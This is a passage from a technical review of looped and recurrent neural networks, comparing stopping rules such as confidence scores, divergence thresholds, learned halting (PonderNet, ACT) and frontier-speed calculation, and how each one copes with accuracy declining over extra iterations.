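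Small changes can add up to a wrong answer if they shrink too slowly. Suppose the margin starts at 5 and loses 1 in the first iteration, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on. The changes shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. It passes 5 at iteration 83, where the answer becomes wrong even though the latest change is only about 0.012. If each change were half the previous one instead, the total loss would never exceed 2 and the answer would stay correct.

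A sensitive output layer can have the same effect even when the state moves much less. If the state is a single number h and the margin is 100 × (h − 0.50), a drift in h from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the margin from +1 to −1. The loop could even pass through the region with the right answer and then converge to 0.49.

Both explanations are possible for Conv-GRU, and measuring the margin along with the state would help tell them apart. The state's movement in the direction that separates the correct answer from its closest competitor is more informative than its overall movement.

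### Ouro past its training range, Huginn within it

Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, compared eight pretrained models on maths problems. After every iteration, they checked how often each model correctly predicted the next token (a word or part of a word) of the problem text. This does not measure how well the models solve the problems.

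| Model | Recall | Iterations in training | Iterations tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | No | 4 | 6 | Fell from 60.5% to 58.0% with the two extra iterations |
| LoopUS-1.7B | No | Up to 20 | 20 | Rose from 24.0% to 42.1% with the second iteration, then flat |
| Huginn | Yes | 32 on average | 16 | Rose from 45.4% to 62.0%, nearly all of it by iteration 10 |
| Parcae and Rec-OLMo | Yes | 8 and 16 on average | 8 and 16 | Rose by 2 to 4 points, then flat |

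Ouro-1.4B's confidence also became a less reliable guide to its accuracy. The average gap between the two was 5.7 percentage points at its lowest and 8.7 after six iterations.

The results for Ouro and Huginn are not directly comparable, because Ouro ran for 1.5 times as many iterations as in training, while Huginn ran for only half its training average. Huginn improved steadily within its training range, but the experiment did not test whether it would keep its accuracy beyond that range. Recall cannot explain the whole contrast, because LoopUS has no recall and still kept its accuracy for 18 further iterations. However, LoopUS does have a component that smooths the changes to its state, and it trained with up to 20 iterations.

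Two versions of Ouro tuned for reasoning got worse with more iterations, even within the range used in training. On most of the datasets, they predicted the text best after the first or second iteration. Between the first and last iterations, 7.0% of the smaller model's predictions changed from wrong to right and 9.1% from right to wrong. This doesn't necessarily mean that the extra iterations harm their reasoning, since the test measures only how well they predict the text of the question.

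The larger Ouro-2.6B also shows that accuracy can fall with more iterations even as the model's state settles. Olszowiec and colleagues count a state as settled if its late changes are less than a quarter the size of its early ones. By that measure, 93% to 96% of the model's tokens settled within six iterations, but its accuracy peaked at iteration four. A late change one-tenth the size of the early ones counts as settled but can still be large enough to alter a close prediction.

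For 3% to 11% of tokens, depending on the model, an earlier iteration made the right prediction but the last one did not. A majority vote over all the iterations never did better than the best single iteration, so knowing that the right answer often appears is not enough to select it.

### What stopping rules need to know

A stopping rule has to work without the correct answer. The common rules rely on different information:

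| Rule | Stopping point | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Known number of steps | A number calculated from the input | A formula for the work each input needs |
| Highest confidence | The iteration with the most confident answer | Outputs from every iteration up to a chosen maximum |
| Small change | The first iteration that barely changes the state or output | A threshold for "barely" |
| Learned halting | The iteration where a trained signal says to stop | Extra training, and usually a preference for shorter runs |
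| Frontier speed | Length divided by speed, n/v | The input's length and a speed measured on solved inputs |

Fan and colleagues used a known number of steps for their main results, stopping after n iterations on most tasks. They also tested a rule based on the network's confidence. After each iteration, the rule takes the network's most likely output, whose symbols have probabilities p₁ to p_m, and computes the average of −ln p_i. A lower average means higher confidence, so the rule selects the iteration with the lowest one.

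For example, suppose the network gives its two output symbols probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 after iteration 10, and 0.99 and 0.98 after iteration 11. The scores are about 0.164 and 0.015, so the rule selects iteration 11, even if the answer there is wrong.

When Fan and colleagues used the stopping rule to choose one iteration for a whole test set of equal-length inputs, accuracy was nearly perfect on every task at the lengths they show in detail. Choosing separately for each input worked almost as well for addition, copying, multiplication and listing distinct symbols. On those tasks, the networks kept producing the same answer for a while after reaching it, although training didn't require this, so the rule could be off by an iteration or two without harm.

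Choosing the stopping iteration separately for each input worked less well for parity and for counting the 1s in a string, where the networks did not keep their answers as they ran more iterations. On a single input, a network can be most confident at the wrong iteration, and averaging confidence over thousands of inputs removes much of that noise. But averaging helps only if all the inputs need the same number of iterations, which is true of equal-length strings but not of mazes.

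The confidence rule also requires running the network for the maximum number of iterations before comparing them, so it doesn't save computation. Fan and colleagues note that the user could instead stop as soon as the score falls below a threshold.

### Small changes and premature stopping

A rule that stops a network when its output changes little between iterations can stop it before it has finished. Kohli and colleagues first used a rule of this kind that had worked for Huginn. It compares the probabilities of all possible answers before and after an iteration by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets are identical, and stops the loop when the divergence falls below 0.01.

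On the knowledge-graph task, this often stopped too early. The output can stay almost unchanged for an iteration because the network is still uncertain rather than finished. For example, while the network is computing the third of ten hops, the output at the answer position may not change.

Kohli and colleagues therefore added a second condition based on entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. If all 200 entities are equally likely, the entropy is ln 200, about 5.3. Under the new rule, the network stops iterating only when the divergence is below 0.01 and the entropy is below 3.00. This improved overall accuracy, and the number of iterations followed the number of hops more closely. The rule also worked reliably in all three runs of the network trained with random numbers of iterations.

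The second condition is quite loose. With natural logarithms, 20 equally likely answers have an entropy of about 3, so the condition mainly prevents stopping when the network has hardly narrowed down the answer, and it cannot detect when the network assigns high probability to a wrong answer.

Comparing outputs can also stop a network when watching its internal state would not, as in Bansal and colleagues' maze network, whose state keeps alternating while its answer stays the same.

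In pretrained models, changes between iterations may also be a poor indicator of how much work a problem needs. Olszowiec and colleagues compared maths problems at five levels of difficulty and found that the models changed their most likely token about equally often at every level. The exception was Huginn on simple arithmetic, where it changed its prediction about 1.3 times per token with one-digit numbers and 1.7 times with three-digit numbers.

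### Learned halting

A network can also learn when to stop. In Adaptive Computation Time, an older method, the network produces a stopping score at each iteration and halts when the total passes a threshold. Training penalizes each additional iteration, and the result is sensitive to the size of that penalty.

Tran and colleagues' Conv-GRU stopped after three iterations with a penalty weight of 0.5, and after about 18 with a weight of 0.0002. The smaller weight made another design, Conv-LiGRU, stop after only two iterations, which they call underthinking.

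Their alternative uses a second task whose answer is known at test time. They rotate each image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and have the network predict the rotation as well as the object. For object recognition, they stop at the iteration with the highest rotation accuracy across the test images. The table gives average accuracy on the most heavily corrupted images, with the average number of iterations in brackets.

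| Network | Learned halting, small penalty | Rotation rule | Best iteration in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-GRU | 50.6% (18) | 51.5% (20) | 52.5% |
| Conv-LiGRU | 50.4% (2) | 52.5% (24) | 52.9% |

The rotation rule came close to the best possible choice, although it gained only one or two points over learned halting. The rule depends on the two tasks becoming easier and harder together. In one example, the network grew more certain that a noisy image showed a cat while still predicting the wrong rotation. Problems such as parity would also need a different second task, because rotating their inputs makes no sense.

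Learned halting can also stop too late. Olszowiec and colleagues found that Ouro's stopping signal came 3.2 to 4.1 iterations after its most likely output token had stopped changing, and LoopUS's came 16.6 iterations after. These models could have produced the same tokens with less computation. Ouro was trained with only four iterations, so a signal this late also does little to keep it from running too long.

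### Learning to halt while adding numbers

The addition networks of Ibrahimli and colleagues use a newer method, PonderNet, which treats the stopping time as a matter of probability. At iteration n, the network gives a probability λ_n of stopping now if it has not stopped already. The probability of stopping at exactly iteration n is therefore

p(n) = λ_n (1 − λ_1)(1 − λ_2) … (1 − λ_(n−1)).

If λ is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 at the first three iterations, the probabilities of stopping there are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.36. The remaining 0.09 is spread over later iterations. In testing, Ibrahimli and colleagues stopped the network once the cumulative probability reached 0.2, which in this example happens at iteration 2.

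Training weights the error at each iteration n by p(n), the probability of stopping there, so the network learns to give good answers at the iterations where it is likely to stop. A small additional penalty keeps the distribution of stopping times close to a preset one that favours short runs.

| Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers with over 99% accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 13 digits | 1.3 |
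| 20 digits | 34 digits | 1.7 |
| 40 digits | 72 digits | 1.8 |

The networks ran more iterations before stopping when the answer was longer, including at lengths beyond the training range. Ibrahimli and colleagues used linear probes and the network's own output layer to track when each digit became readable from the state. Later digits became readable at later iterations, and the stopping probability for a digit rose after its value had become readable. The stopping signal therefore seems to respond to the progress of the computation, but the evidence is limited to the order of these events because they did not test the link by altering the state.

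The version with a fixed number of iterations did worse, but it lacked both PonderNet's stopping rule and its training on answers from many different iterations. That training helps other looped networks even without learned halting, so the stopping rule may not explain the difference. Training with PonderNet and then testing at a fixed number of iterations would isolate the stopping rule's contribution.

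The networks eventually failed even though they could use more iterations. Ibrahimli and colleagues suggest several causes, including a bias toward short runs, the cap on the number of iterations and gradual drift in the computation.

### Calculating the stopping point from the frontier

When a network solves its input from left to right at a steady speed, the user can calculate when it should finish. Zhang and colleagues propose stopping after

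T = n/v, rounded up,

where n is the input's length and v is the number of positions solved per iteration, measured on inputs no longer than those in training.

A small S4 network trained on the logarithmic budget has a speed of 2 positions per iteration, so a 48-element input needs 48/2 = 24 iterations. The training schedule would allow only nine, enough for about 18 positions. In a test at this length, stopping at the calculated 24 iterations did far better than following the schedule and nearly as well as using the best iteration count found by trying many.

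Zhang and colleagues' measurements at other lengths provide another check on the rule. The table combines the typical speed of each kind of network with the average share of correct positions after different numbers of iterations.

| Network | Length | Speed | Calculated stop | Correct at that point | Best measured | Correct after 48 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4, small | 32 | 2.0 | 16 | 97% | 97% | 78% |
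| S4, large | 32 | 2.73 | 12 | 96% | 96% | 64% |
| A5, retrained on the logarithmic budget | 32 | 2.0 | 16 | 76% | 76% | 13% |
| S4, small | 64 | 2.0 | 32 | 60% | 66% | 55% |

At 32 elements, the calculated point matches the best measured result in all three cases. At 64 elements, it misses the best result, which is itself poor. The rule assumes that the frontier keeps its speed to the end, but these networks become unreliable past the lengths they trained on, and no choice of stopping point can fix that.

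Errors in the measured speed matter more on longer inputs. Speeds among the small S4 networks ranged from 1.86 to 2.42, which gives stopping points from 14 to 18 iterations for 32 elements and from 27 to 35 for 64. Measuring each network's speed is therefore better than relying on the typical speed.

Unlike the confidence rule, this rule gives the number of iterations before the run begins. It works only if the frontier advances at a steady pace and the input's length reflects the number of steps, so it would not apply directly to mazes or to the networks in Wu and colleagues' work that changed pace partway through a walk.

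### Preventing decline or stopping before it

All of these rules avoid overthinking by taking the network's output before it deteriorates. They do not change the network, so its output would still deteriorate if it ran for longer. They also cannot help when the network never produces the correct answer.

Changes to the network or its training can reduce the decline itself. Recall reduced it in the convolutional networks on strings and mazes, but was not enough on chess, on Kohli and colleagues' look-ups or in Conv-GRU. Conv-LiGRU, which removes one of Conv-GRU's gates and changes its activation function and normalisation, declined much less on corrupted images. Training with a random number of iterations slowed the decline in Kohli and colleagues' networks. These remedies have been shown to work only on particular tasks and over the range of iterations tested. Only a guaranteed fixed point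 would justify assuming that they work for an unlimited number of iterations.

PonderNet could belong to either group, since it changes both the training and the stopping point. To find out which, one can keep running the loop past the stopping signal and check whether the correct digits stay correct. The same test applies to any remedy with its own stopping rule.

If a network overshoots, the proper solution is to stop it at the right time, because its rule should continue to the next value. A more stable loop is better for a network that deteriorates, because it gives the user a wider range of safe stopping points. The two approaches also work well together. Fan and colleagues' confidence rule was most reliable for individual inputs on the tasks where the network already held its answer for several iterations.
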